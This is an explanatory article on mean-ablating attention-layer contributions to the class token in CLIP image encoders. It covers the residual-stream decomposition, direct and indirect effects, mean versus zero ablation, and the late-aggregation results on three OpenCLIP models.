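# Mean-ablating attention-layer contributions to the class token in CLIP image encoders

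## What are CLIP's image encoder and its class token?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that represent images and texts as vectors to measure how well a picture and a sentence match. In the CLIP models that use a vision transformer, the image's vector is computed from the class token, a position in the network that every layer adds to. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) replaced the early and middle attention layers' contributions to the class token with their averages over many images, and the models still classified photographs almost as well. Accuracy fell sharply only when they extended the replacement into the last four attention layers.

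The experiment tests which layers contribute directly to the final vector. It cannot show that the early layers do little, because it left unchanged everything they pass on to later layers. The difference between contributing directly and contributing through later layers depends on how the image encoder works.

### Training on image-text pairs

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP at OpenAI. A CLIP model has two parts that learn together. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, the image embedding, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Both vectors therefore lie in one shared space, and the match between an image $I$ and a text $t$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

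$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\;\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

Here $M_{\text{image}}$ and $M_{\text{text}}$ are the image and text encoders. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Their lengths cancel out, so only direction matters.

The training data were 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. A training step takes a batch of $N$ such pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text, $N^2$ numbers in all. Training pushes up the $N$ similarities that belong to real pairs and pushes down the other $N^2-N$. For image $i$ the loss is

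$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(I_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(I_i,t_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a number that the model also learns. A mirror-image term asks for the right image given the text, and the total loss averages the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one correct text among 32,768 candidates, and a single step compared about 1.07 billion pairings.

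The team chose this "contrastive" objective because it was more efficient. They had first trained a transformer to predict an image's caption word by word, and it learned to recognise the classes of a standard benchmark three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occur in the caption, regardless of order. Switching from predicting words to matching images with captions made learning another four times as efficient.

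The loss depends on the image encoder only through the image embedding. No part of it rewards a particular layer for performing a particular function, so any division of labour between the layers develops during training.

### Zero-shot classification

A trained CLIP model can classify images without using labelled examples of the classes, which is called "zero-shot" classification. The user puts the name of each candidate class into a template such as "An image of a {class}", which gives sentences like "An image of a Chihuahua". The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the model predicts the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of images for which this prediction is correct.

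In practice researchers often use many templates per class. Radford and colleagues averaged the text embeddings of 80 templates on ImageNet, which gained 3.5 percentage points over the single template "A photo of a {label}." Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, follow the same procedure: they average the embeddings of a class's prompts, scale the result to length one to get a class vector $c_j$, and choose

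$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_j\;\langle \phi(x),\,c_j\rangle,$$

with $\phi(x)$ the image embedding of $x$, also scaled to length one. Only the winner matters in this formula. An image embedding can move some way in the shared space without any change in the prediction, provided that the correct class stays ahead of its nearest rival.

The ablation results use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that made it a standard benchmark from 2010 on. The version commonly used to test CLIP has 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be right for about one image in a thousand.

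### One image on its way through the encoder

Radford and colleagues built some CLIP models with a convolutional network as the image encoder and others with a vision transformer. Only the vision transformers have a class token. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced their design, which uses the transformer, an architecture for text, but gives it pieces of an image instead of words.

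ViT-L-14, a mid-sized model, cuts a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in total. Each patch consists of 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours). A learned linear map turns them into a vector of 1,024 numbers, the patch token. The encoder then adds a learned position embedding, a different vector for each place in the grid, because the patch contents alone don't show where in the picture they came from.

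The encoder adds one more vector, the class token, to these 256. Dosovitskiy and colleagues modelled it on a similar token in the language model BERT. It doesn't correspond to any part of the image. Its starting value is learned during training and fixed afterwards, so it is the same for every image. CLIP applies an additional normalisation before the first layer, but it normalises each token separately, so the class token still doesn't depend on the image when it enters that layer.

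The 257 tokens now pass through a stack of blocks, 24 of them in ViT-L-14. Each block has two steps, an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), a small network that processes each token separately. Let $Z^l$ stand for all the tokens as they enter block $l$, with $L$ blocks in total. Then

$$\hat{Z}^{l}=Z^{l}+\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(\mathrm{LN}(Z^{l})),\qquad Z^{l+1}=\hat{Z}^{l}+\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\mathrm{LN}(\hat{Z}^{l})),\qquad l=0,\dots,L-1.$$

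MSA (multi-head self-attention) is the attention layer. LN is layer normalization, which subtracts each token vector's mean from it, divides the result by the vector's standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

The plus signs mean that each layer computes an output from the current tokens and adds it to them, rather than overwriting them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call each token's running vector its residual stream. They note that at any depth it is the sum of the token's original value and the outputs of all earlier layers, and that information a layer adds persists unless a later layer actively removes it. They studied language models, but the same arithmetic applies here. The ablation relies on the fact that, at the end of ViT-L-14, the class token is its starting value plus 48 additions, 24 from attention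 layers and 24 from MLP layers.

After the last block the encoder keeps the class token and discards all 256 patch tokens. It normalises the class token a final time and multiplies it by a learned projection matrix $P$, which maps the 1,024 numbers to the 768 dimensions of the shared space:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P\;\mathrm{LN}\big([Z^{L}]_{\text{cls}}\big)$$

The subscript "cls" denotes the class token. The encoder computes the image embedding from this token alone, so the patch tokens can affect the embedding only if an attention layer carries their content to the class token. Anything the last block adds to the patch tokens has no effect on the embedding, because no attention layer follows that block.

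### How the class token gets information about the image

An MLP layer computes its update to the class token from the class token alone, so the class token gets information about the image only through attention. The class token starts with the same value for every image, and without attention it would still be the same for every image after all 24 MLP layers. The MLP layers' outputs may well differ between images, but only because these layers transform information that attention has already added from the patches.

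An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, 16 per layer in ViT-L-14. For the class token, each head computes one attention weight for every token, the class token included. The weights come from comparing a vector derived from the class token (the "query") with a vector derived from each token (its "key"), and they always add up to 1. The head then passes every token through a learned linear map and takes the average of the results, using these weights. Adding up the heads gives the layer's whole output at the class token:

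$$\big[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}\big]_{\text{cls}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,\mathrm{LN}(z_i^{l})$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of patches, $H$ the number of heads, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ the weight that head $h$ of layer $l$ gives to token $i$, $z_i^l$ that token's vector on entering the layer, and $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ the head's linear map. If a head puts most of its weight on the patches that show the dog's face, it adds mostly a transformed copy of those patch tokens to the class token.

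The class token can pick up information about the image in any layer, including the first. The query in the first attention layer is the same for all images, because the class token is, but the keys and patch contents already differ. Elhage and colleagues' remark about persistence implies that the class token could then keep this information until the last layer. The architecture would therefore allow a model to fill its class token steadily across all layers, or mostly in the first few. Experiments on trained CLIP models showed that the class token instead receives most of its usable content in the last few attention layers, a pattern called late aggregation below.

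The patch tokens also have their own residual streams, and they attend to one another in every block. By the time a patch token reaches layer 20 of ViT-L-14, twenty blocks have updated it, and it may hold information from across the image. A late attention layer that copies from the patch tokens therefore copies information that earlier layers computed. So early layers can be essential to the image embedding even if they add very little to the class token directly.

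### The three models and their layers

Gandelsman and colleagues ran their experiments on three models from OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation of CLIP. All three were trained on LAION-2B, a set of 2.32 billion images with English text. LAION-2B is the English part of the public collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs presented in *LAION-5B* (2022). Cherti and colleagues trained OpenCLIP models of these sizes on LAION-2B, using OpenAI's vision transformer designs and staying close to its training recipe, but with larger batches. The largest of Gandelsman's three models, ViT-H-14, has no counterpart among OpenAI's original vision transformers, the largest of which was ViT-L-14.

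In the names, ViT stands for vision transformer, B, L and H stand for the sizes Base, Large and Huge, and the number is the side of a patch in pixels. The depths, widths and embedding sizes in the table come from Cherti and colleagues, and the head counts for the three sizes come from Dosovitskiy and colleagues. The patch counts are for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Model | Layers | Last four layers | Patch tokens | Numbers per token | Heads per attention layer | Size of image embedding |
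|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 12 | 8–11 | 196 | 768 | 12 | 512 |
| ViT-L-14 | 24 | 20–23 | 256 | 1,024 | 16 | 768 |
| ViT-H-14 | 32 | 28–31 | 256 | 1,280 | 16 | 1,024 |

"Layers" here means blocks, so a model with 24 layers has 24 attention layers and 24 MLP layers. Layers are numbered from 0, so the last layer of ViT-L-14 is layer 23. Gandelsman and colleagues number layers from 1 in their equations but from 0 in their labels for individual heads, so "L23" in those labels is also the last layer of ViT-L-14. The last four layers are a third of the layers in ViT-B-16 but only an eighth of those in ViT-H-14.

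## How is one attention layer's contribution separated out and replaced by its mean?

Gandelsman and colleagues could replace individual layers' contributions because the image embedding, like the final class token, can be written as a sum of one term for the starting value and one for each layer. The only complication is the final normalisation.

### The embedding as a sum of layer terms

It is easiest to leave out the final layer normalization at first, so that the embedding is simply $P[Z^L]_{\text{cls}}$. In a model with $L$ blocks the last one is block $L-1$, and its two update steps give

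$$[Z^{L}]_{\text{cls}}=[\hat{Z}^{L-1}]_{\text{cls}}+[\mathrm{MLP}^{L-1}]_{\text{cls}}=[Z^{L-1}]_{\text{cls}}+[\mathrm{MSA}^{L-1}]_{\text{cls}}+[\mathrm{MLP}^{L-1}]_{\text{cls}},$$

where $\mathrm{MSA}^{l}$ and $\mathrm{MLP}^{l}$ now stand for the outputs of the two layers of block $l$. The first term on the right, $[Z^{L-1}]_{\text{cls}}$, is the class token as it entered the last block, which is also what block $L-2$ put out. The same two steps therefore split it into the class token entering block $L-2$ and two more layer outputs. Repeating this down to block 0 leaves only the starting value and the layer outputs. Multiplication by $P$ is linear, so it applies to each term separately:

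$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P[Z^{0}]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}P[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}P[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}]_{\text{cls}}$$

For ViT-L-14 this makes 49 vectors of 768 numbers each: one for the starting value, 24 for the attention layers and 24 for the MLP layers. The equation is exact however complicated the calculation inside a layer is, including the layer normalization at its input, because it uses only what the layer adds at the end. Below, $c_l(I)=P[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}]_{\text{cls}}$ is the term of attention layer $l$ for image $I$.

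All 49 vectors lie in CLIP's shared image-text space, so we can take the inner product of each one with the vector of a sentence such as "An image of a Chihuahua". These 49 inner products add up to the inner product of the whole image embedding with the sentence's vector. A layer's term can therefore raise the score of one class and lower that of another, and these effects can be compared directly between layers.

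Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, automated the derivation for transformers with less regular designs. Their program works backwards from the finished representation through the operations that produced it. At an addition it follows both branches, and at a linear map it applies the map to every part found so far. It stops at a nonlinear operation, such as the activation function inside an MLP layer, because applying such an operation to a sum is not the same as applying it to each part and adding the results.

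The program could trace contributions further back than a layer's own output. An attention layer forms weighted averages of its input tokens, so with the weights taken as given, its output is a sum over everything that earlier layers wrote into those tokens. Balasubramanian and colleagues stop tracing at each component's input to keep the number of terms manageable, and the equation above does the same. If layer 5 writes something into a patch token and layer 20 copies it to the class token, it counts as part of layer 20's term.

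### Splitting an attention term into heads and tokens

The output of an attention layer at the class token is a sum over its heads and over the tokens from which each head copies. Multiplying that sum by $P$ gives one small vector for every combination of token $i$, layer $l$ and head $h$:

$$c_{i,l,h}(I)=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,\mathrm{LN}(z_i^{l}),\qquad c_l(I)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N}c_{i,l,h}(I)$$

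ViT-L-14 has 24 × 16 = 384 heads and 257 tokens, so this split produces 98,688 vectors per image. Summing these vectors over the tokens gives each head's contribution, which Gandelsman and colleagues use to describe the heads of the last four layers in words. Summing over layers and heads instead gives the contribution of each image position, which they use to draw heatmaps of the regions that move the embedding towards a given text.

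Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that token $i$ in this formula is the token as it enters layer $l$, not the original image patch. Earlier blocks may have mixed in content from the rest of the image, so a large contribution from one position does not prove that the decisive pixels are there.

The formula also leaves out the bias vectors, which are constants that a layer adds after its linear maps. They belong to no particular token or head, and Balasubramanian and colleagues divide each one equally among the terms that pass through its linear map.

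The 24 vectors $c_l(I)$ are enough to ablate whole layers. Averaging is linear, so replacing each of a layer's 16 head contributions by its own mean has the same effect as replacing the layer's term by its mean. The procedure also works for a few heads at a time. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) applies it to single heads of ViT-L-14 to find which contribute to gender and age bias when the model classifies people's occupations.

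### Folding in the final layer normalization

Written out, the final layer normalization is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta.$$

Here $x$ is the class token after the last block, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its entries (1,024 in ViT-L-14), $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Because the formula divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the terms of the sum together, one can't normalise each term separately and add up the results.

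Gandelsman and colleagues get round this by measuring $\mu$ and $\sigma$ while the encoder processes the image and then treating them as fixed numbers. The normalisation becomes a multiplication and a subtraction:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=a\odot x-b,\qquad a=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},\qquad b=\frac{\mu\,\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}-\beta$$

The decomposition absorbs the factor $a$ into the projection matrix, which then differs slightly from image to image. The subtracted part $b$ doesn't belong to any particular layer, so it is divided equally among all the vectors $c_{i,l,h}$. In ViT-L-14, every attention layer has the same number of these vectors, so each layer receives 1/24 of $b$. With these two changes, the terms again add up exactly to the encoder's output embedding.

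For example, suppose a token has only two entries, (2, 6), and is the sum of the terms (1, 1) and (1, 5), with $\gamma$ equal to 1 and $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ equal to 0. The token's mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 2, so the normalised token is (−1, 1). Dividing each term by 2 gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5). The mean divided by the standard deviation, 4/2 = 2, must also be subtracted from both entries. This is split equally between the two terms, so 1 is subtracted from each entry of each term. The results, (−0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), add up to the normalised token.

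Sharing the subtracted part equally among the terms is a convention, and other ways of dividing it would give the same total. The size of a single term therefore depends partly on how the subtracted part is divided. In the example, the first term, (1, 1), only raises the mean, which the normalisation removes again, but it ends up as (−0.5, −0.5). Mean-ablation is largely insensitive to this choice because it uses only the difference between a term and its average. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, remark that most of what the normalisation adds to the terms is constant and disappears when one subtracts the mean. This is strictly true of the part that comes from $\beta$, but the part that comes from $\mu$ and $\sigma$ varies with the image, so a little of it can remain.

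Fixing the scale also introduces an error. Changing some terms changes the standard deviation of the sum, so a recomputed normalisation would divide by a different number. The post *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that in GPT-2 Small, a language model, the contributions of attention heads calculated with the stored scale differed by about 50% on average from those calculated with a recomputed one. A wrong scale by itself should do less harm to CLIP's classifications, because it rescales everything except the part from $\beta$ by a common factor, and such a factor does not change the cosine.

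### Direct and indirect effects

A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the final class token through the residual stream, without passing through any later layer. For attention layer $l$, this is the term $c_l(I)$. The layer's indirect effect is the change it causes in the embedding by altering the inputs of later layers.

Attention layer 5 of ViT-L-14 has both direct and indirect effects. It updates all 257 tokens, but only its update to the class token appears in the sum, as $c_5(I)$. The other 256 updates go to patch tokens and have only an indirect effect, because they can change which patches a later head attends to and what that head copies. The update to the class token has both effects, since it stays in the residual stream until the end and is also part of every later layer's input.

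The last attention layer can have an indirect effect only through the last MLP layer, which is the only layer after it. The last MLP layer has only a direct effect, because no layer follows it.

Papers use the term "indirect effect" differently. In their work on neurons, the single units inside MLP layers, Gandelsman and colleagues measure it by replacing a neuron's activation with its mean for each token and recording how the final output changes. That change includes whatever the neuron adds directly. They also identify a "second-order effect", which runs from the neuron through exactly one later attention layer and then straight to the output. This is the simplest part of the indirect effect as defined here, because the path has only one intermediate layer.

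### The ablation step by step

With the terms defined, the ablation takes four steps.

1. Run every image $I$ through the unaltered encoder. Store its embedding $M(I)$ (short for $M_{\text{image}}(I)$) and the term $c_l(I)$ of each attention layer.
2. Average each layer's term over all images to get $\bar{c}_l$, one fixed vector per layer.
3. Choose a set $K$ of layers to ablate and calculate a new embedding for each image:

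$$M_K(I)=M(I)-\sum_{k\in K}\big(c_k(I)-\bar{c}_k\big)$$

4. Classify every image again by comparing $M_K(I)$ with the same class vectors as before, and compare the zero-shot accuracy with that of the original embeddings.

The formula in the third step replaces each ablated layer's term for the current image with that layer's average. Gandelsman and colleagues computed these averages over the ImageNet validation set, without using the class labels, and then measured accuracy on the same images.

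For a cumulative ablation up to layer $l$, the set $K$ contains layers 0 to $l$. In ViT-L-14, ablating all attention layers before the last four means $K=\{0,\dots,19\}$, so 20 of the 24 attention terms become constants. $K$ can also include MLP terms. The encoder has to process each image only once for any number of sets, because each ablation only adds and subtracts stored vectors.

If $K$ contained every term, every image would have the average embedding, so the model would assign them all to one class and do no better than random guessing. Ablating the starting value of the class token would change almost nothing, because it is the same for every image and only the scale of the final normalisation varies.

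The replacement happens in the final sum, after the encoder has finished. When $K$ contains layers 0 to 19, the stored term of layer 20 is unchanged, and layer 20 computed that term from tokens that included the earlier layers' original outputs. The replacement therefore removes the image-specific part of the earlier layers' direct effects but keeps all their indirect effects.

Another common kind of ablation intervenes while the network is running. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) describes this for language models, setting an activation to a new value during the forward pass and letting the change propagate. Applied to layer 5 of ViT-L-14, this would change the input of every later block, and therefore the terms of all later layers. The resulting embedding would reflect the direct and indirect effects together. The embedding $M_K(I)$ instead combines terms from an undisturbed run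 with averages, and in general no run of the encoder would produce it. It measures only how much the classification depends on what the chosen layers themselves wrote into the class token about this particular image.

### A two-class example

Suppose the shared space has two dimensions and there are two classes. The text vector for "dog" is (1, 0) and the one for "cat" is (0, 1). The model classifies an image as "dog" if the first number of its embedding is larger and "cat" if the second is. The embedding has only two terms, one from an early layer and one from a late layer. Image A shows a dog and image B shows a cat.

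| | Image A (dog) | Image B (cat) |
|---|---|---|
| Early term | (3.0, 3.1) | (3.1, 3.0) |
| Late term | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.2, 1.0) |
| Full embedding | (4.0, 3.3): dog | (3.3, 4.0): cat |
| Early term replaced by its mean (3.05, 3.05) | (4.05, 3.25): dog | (3.25, 4.05): cat |
| Late term replaced by its mean (0.6, 0.6) | (3.6, 3.7): cat, wrong | (3.7, 3.6): dog, wrong |

The early term is about four times as long as the late one and makes up most of both embeddings. Mean-ablating the early term leaves both answers right because it is nearly the same for the two images. Each of its numbers differs from its mean by only 0.05, compared with 0.4 for the late term. Mean-ablating the late term makes both answers wrong. Mean-ablation measures how much a term varies between images, which can be little even when the term is large.

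In the example, removing the early layer's variation makes the model slightly more confident. The dog's lead in image A grows from 0.7 to 0.8, because the early term pointed slightly towards "cat" for the dog and "dog" for the cat.

The same calculation works for any number of classes. Let $t_y$ be the text vector of the correct class and $t_j$ that of a rival, both of length one. The lead of the correct class over the rival, leaving aside the length of the image embedding, is $m(I)=\langle M(I),\,t_y-t_j\rangle$. After the ablation it is

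$$m_K(I)=m(I)-\sum_{k\in K}\big\langle c_k(I)-\bar{c}_k,\;t_y-t_j\big\rangle.$$

The prediction stays right as long as this number is positive for every rival. For image A, the late term deviates from its mean by (0.4, −0.4). The inner product of this deviation with $t_y-t_j=(1,-1)$ is 0.8, so replacing the term with its mean reduces the lead from 0.7 to −0.1.

Mean-ablating a term that varies between images therefore doesn't always lower the accuracy. If the early term were (3, 3) for image A and (5, 5) for image B, it would vary by the same amount in both directions, and mean-ablating it would not change either answer. Similarly, mean-ablating a layer whose term varies with a photo's brightness might have little effect on accuracy if brightness doesn't help to tell the classes apart. The accuracy changes only when the lost variation separates the classes and is large enough to change which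 class scores highest for some images.

Because the formula sums the layers' contributions, ablating layers together can give a different result from ablating them one at a time. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.7 and each of two layers contributes 0.4 to that lead through its deviation from the mean. Ablating either layer alone leaves a lead of 0.3, but ablating both puts the correct class 0.1 behind. A cumulative ablation of 20 layers that barely lowers accuracy is therefore stronger evidence than 20 separate ablations that each do no harm. The deviations could still be cancelling each other, with one layer favouring the correct class and another favouring its rival.

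### Why the mean and not zero

Another pair of images shows the problem with setting a term to zero, which is the simplest way to remove it. The text vectors are the same as before, but the early term is now identical for both images.

| | Image A (dog) | Image B (cat) |
|---|---|---|
| Early term | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Late term | (3.0, 0.2) | (2.2, 1.0) |
| Full embedding | (5.0, 4.2): dog | (4.2, 5.0): cat |
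| Early term set to zero | (3.0, 0.2): dog | (2.2, 1.0): dog, wrong |
| Early term replaced by its mean (2, 4) | (5.0, 4.2): dog | (4.2, 5.0): cat |

The early term adds 2 to the score of "cat" relative to "dog" for every image, so it contains no information about which image the model was given. The late term alone favours "dog" by 2.8 for the dog image and by 1.2 for the cat image. Zero-ablating the early term removes the offset, so both images are classified as dogs and accuracy halves. Mean-ablating it changes nothing, because the mean of a constant is the constant itself.

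One could also move the offset from the early layer to the late one. The early term would then be (0, 0) for both images, and the late term would be (5.0, 4.2) for the dog and (4.2, 5.0) for the cat. Both embeddings would stay the same, but zeroing the early term would now do no harm. The result of zero-ablation therefore depends on how a constant is divided between the terms. This matters in CLIP because the part subtracted by the normalisation is shared equally among the terms, and a different convention would change what zeroing a layer does. However, the way the constant from $\beta$ is divided does not affect mean-ablation.

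Each term is the sum of its mean and a deviation that depends on the image, $c_k(I)=\bar{c}_k+\delta_k(I)$. Zero-ablation removes both parts, while mean-ablation removes only the deviation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses the same split for attention heads in language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that nothing in a model's training makes zero a neutral value for a component's output.

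Setting a component's output to zero during the forward pass has a second drawback. It may give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, and those layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to the information removed. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero-ablation is the more aggressive method. The smaller models extracted in that study had to keep more components to perform well when zeros were used.

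The same worry has come up for image encoders. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) studies registers, extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image, in a family of vision transformers trained without text. Setting the registers to zero in DINOv3, one of these models, lowered classification accuracy by 36.6 percentage points. Since the registers of a working model never resemble zero vectors, the study also replaced them with their averages, with random noise of matching mean and variance, and with registers from other images. It concludes that zeroing exaggerates how much the model depends on the registers' content.

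This second reason doesn't apply to the CLIP experiment, because no later layer receives the replaced terms. Zeroing a term in the final sum would still cause the problem in the second example, because it also deletes a constant offset that the comparison between classes may depend on.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing units did significantly less damage than replacing them with their mean in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. This may be because units in such networks often output exactly zero, which makes zero a more common value for them than the mean. The attention terms in CLIP are weighted sums of transformed tokens, with no step that would make zero a frequent value.

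Zero-ablation is appropriate for testing whether a model can do without a component altogether, because it removes the component's constant part too. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it for this purpose, partly because the versions of mean-ablation tried there often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. For late aggregation, however, the question is which layers write the part of the class token that depends on the image, so an offset that is the same for all images should not count.

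Work on language models also commonly uses other replacement values. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson propose replacing a component's output with the constant that minimizes the model's loss. The mean is one candidate for this constant. If replacing the output with its mean hardly lowers accuracy, the best constant can hardly do worse by that measure, so the choice between them matters mainly when mean ablation lowers accuracy substantially.

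The other option, resample ablation, replaces a component's output with its output for a different, randomly chosen input, the donor. In the first example, replacing image A's early term with image B's produces (4.1, 3.2), which is still classified as a dog. Replacing its late term instead produces (3.2, 4.1), which is classified as a cat. McGrath and colleagues stress that resampling averages the effects of many replacements, whereas mean-ablation inserts one average value. In CLIP's final sum, averaging an image's resampled embeddings over all possible donors gives exactly its mean-ablated embedding. The accuracies can still differ, because each resampled embedding also includes the donor's deviation from the mean, which may point towards the donor's class.

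## What did the original experiments on three CLIP models find?

Gandelsman and colleagues released their paper in October 2023 and gave a talk on it at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. They were the first to report late aggregation in CLIP, but the ablation was only a preliminary step toward describing individual attention heads in words. ViT-L-14 alone has 384 heads, so they first looked for the layers whose heads contribute most to the image embedding, then described only the 64 heads in the last four layers.

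Without ablation, ViT-B-16, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14 correctly classify 70.22%, 75.25% and 77.95% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. One percentage point is therefore 500 images.

### The cumulative curves

The main experiment cumulatively ablates the attention layers from layer 0 upward. It produces one curve per model, with the number of replaced attention layers on the horizontal axis.

In all three models, accuracy stays roughly level until the ablation reaches the last four layers, then falls. ViT-B-16 starts at 70.22% and stays roughly level while layers 0 to 7 are mean-ablated, then falls steeply over layers 8 to 11. ViT-L-14 stays level through layer 19 and falls over layers 20 to 23. ViT-H-14 stays level through layer 27 and falls over layers 28 to 31.

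The values along these curves appear only in a plot whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 80%, so a loss of one percentage point is hard to see. Gandelsman and colleagues write that replacing everything before the last four attention layers "does not change the accuracy significantly", but they don't report a statistical test or a number for that point on any of the curves. "Level" here means that accuracy stays within a few points of its starting value.

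Accuracy has to collapse once enough terms are constant. If every term were replaced by its average, the model would give all images the same answer, which would be right for 0.1% of them because the validation set has 50 images of each class. The experiment shows where the collapse happens. If each attention layer had contributed an equal share of the useful information, we would expect accuracy to start dropping well before the last four layers.

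At the right-hand end of each curve, all the attention terms are constant, but the MLP terms still vary between images, so accuracy needn't be exactly 0.1%. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports that replacing all attention terms at once with their averages over a batch of images, while leaving the MLP terms unchanged, reduces ImageNet accuracy to 0.13% for ViT-B-16, 0.05% for ViT-L-14 and 0.03% for ViT-H-14. Accuracy can fall below 0.1% because the model still gives a few different answers across the images, and these can be wrong more often than a constant answer.

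Despite these numbers, the MLP terms may contain information about the class. The averaged attention terms probably give a few classes a constant lead over the others, and the MLP terms may vary too little to overturn it.

The curves show that the last four attention layers' terms, together with the MLP terms, are enough for nearly normal accuracy. Because the experiments replaced attention terms from layer 0 upward, they don't show whether the early terms would also be enough. If the early terms duplicated all the information in the late ones, replacing the early terms would do no harm while the late ones remained, and the curves would look the same. Testing this requires replacing the late terms and keeping the early ones.

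### The MLP terms

In a separate experiment, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the terms of all MLP layers at once (12 in ViT-B-16, 24 in ViT-L-14 and 32 in ViT-H-14). They also ablated the contribution of the class token's attention to itself, first alone and then together with the MLP terms. The table gives the zero-shot accuracies in per cent.

| Model | No ablation | MLP terms ablated | Class token's attention to itself ablated | Both ablated |
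|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

Ablating the MLP terms lowers accuracy by 1.13 percentage points in ViT-L-14 and 1.65 in ViT-H-14. The team calls the MLP layers' direct effect negligible, which is fair for these two larger models but slightly understates the effect in ViT-B-16, where accuracy falls by 3.18 points. Its count of correctly classified images falls by 1,590, or about one in 22.

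The larger loss in ViT-B-16 may depend on details of the set-up. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration* repeats the MLP ablation on models of the same three sizes and finds losses of 0.85 points for ViT-B-16, 0.79 for ViT-L-14 and 1.04 for ViT-H-14. The losses are small in both experiments, but ViT-B-16 loses much more than the other models only in the 2023 experiment. The later paper's unablated models are 1.2 to 1.6 points less accurate than those of Gandelsman and colleagues, so the two experiments differ in more than the averaging.

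This ablation also keeps all indirect effects, so the loss of one to three points cannot be used to estimate how well CLIP would work without its MLP layers.

### The class token's attention to itself

Each head's average over the tokens includes the class token itself, so part of what the head writes there is a transformed copy of what the class token already contained. Gandelsman and colleagues added up these parts over all layers and heads, in the earlier notation

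$$\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H}c_{0,l,h}(I),$$

and replaced the sum with its average. They wanted to know whether they could leave this part out when drawing heatmaps, because it doesn't belong to any place in the image.

The result also matters for late aggregation, the claim that the class token collects its information late. An early layer could write something useful into the class token, and a head in layer 22 could later read it from there and write it back. The decomposition would count this copy as part of layer 22's term, although the class token had contained the information for many layers. If this happened on a large scale, the cumulative curves would look the same, but the claim would be misleading.

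The ablation removes every such copy and lowers classification accuracy by only 0.85, 0.87 and 1.06 points in the three models. So most of what the late heads write that matters for classification comes from the patch tokens. The class token's earlier content could still matter through the queries, because this ablation leaves the attention weights unchanged.

### How small a difference means anything

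In the table, ViT-B-16's accuracy is 67.04% with only the MLP terms ablated, but 0.28 points (140 images) higher, at 67.32%, when the class token's attention to itself is ablated as well. This pair of numbers looks wrong, because the additional ablation should lower accuracy.

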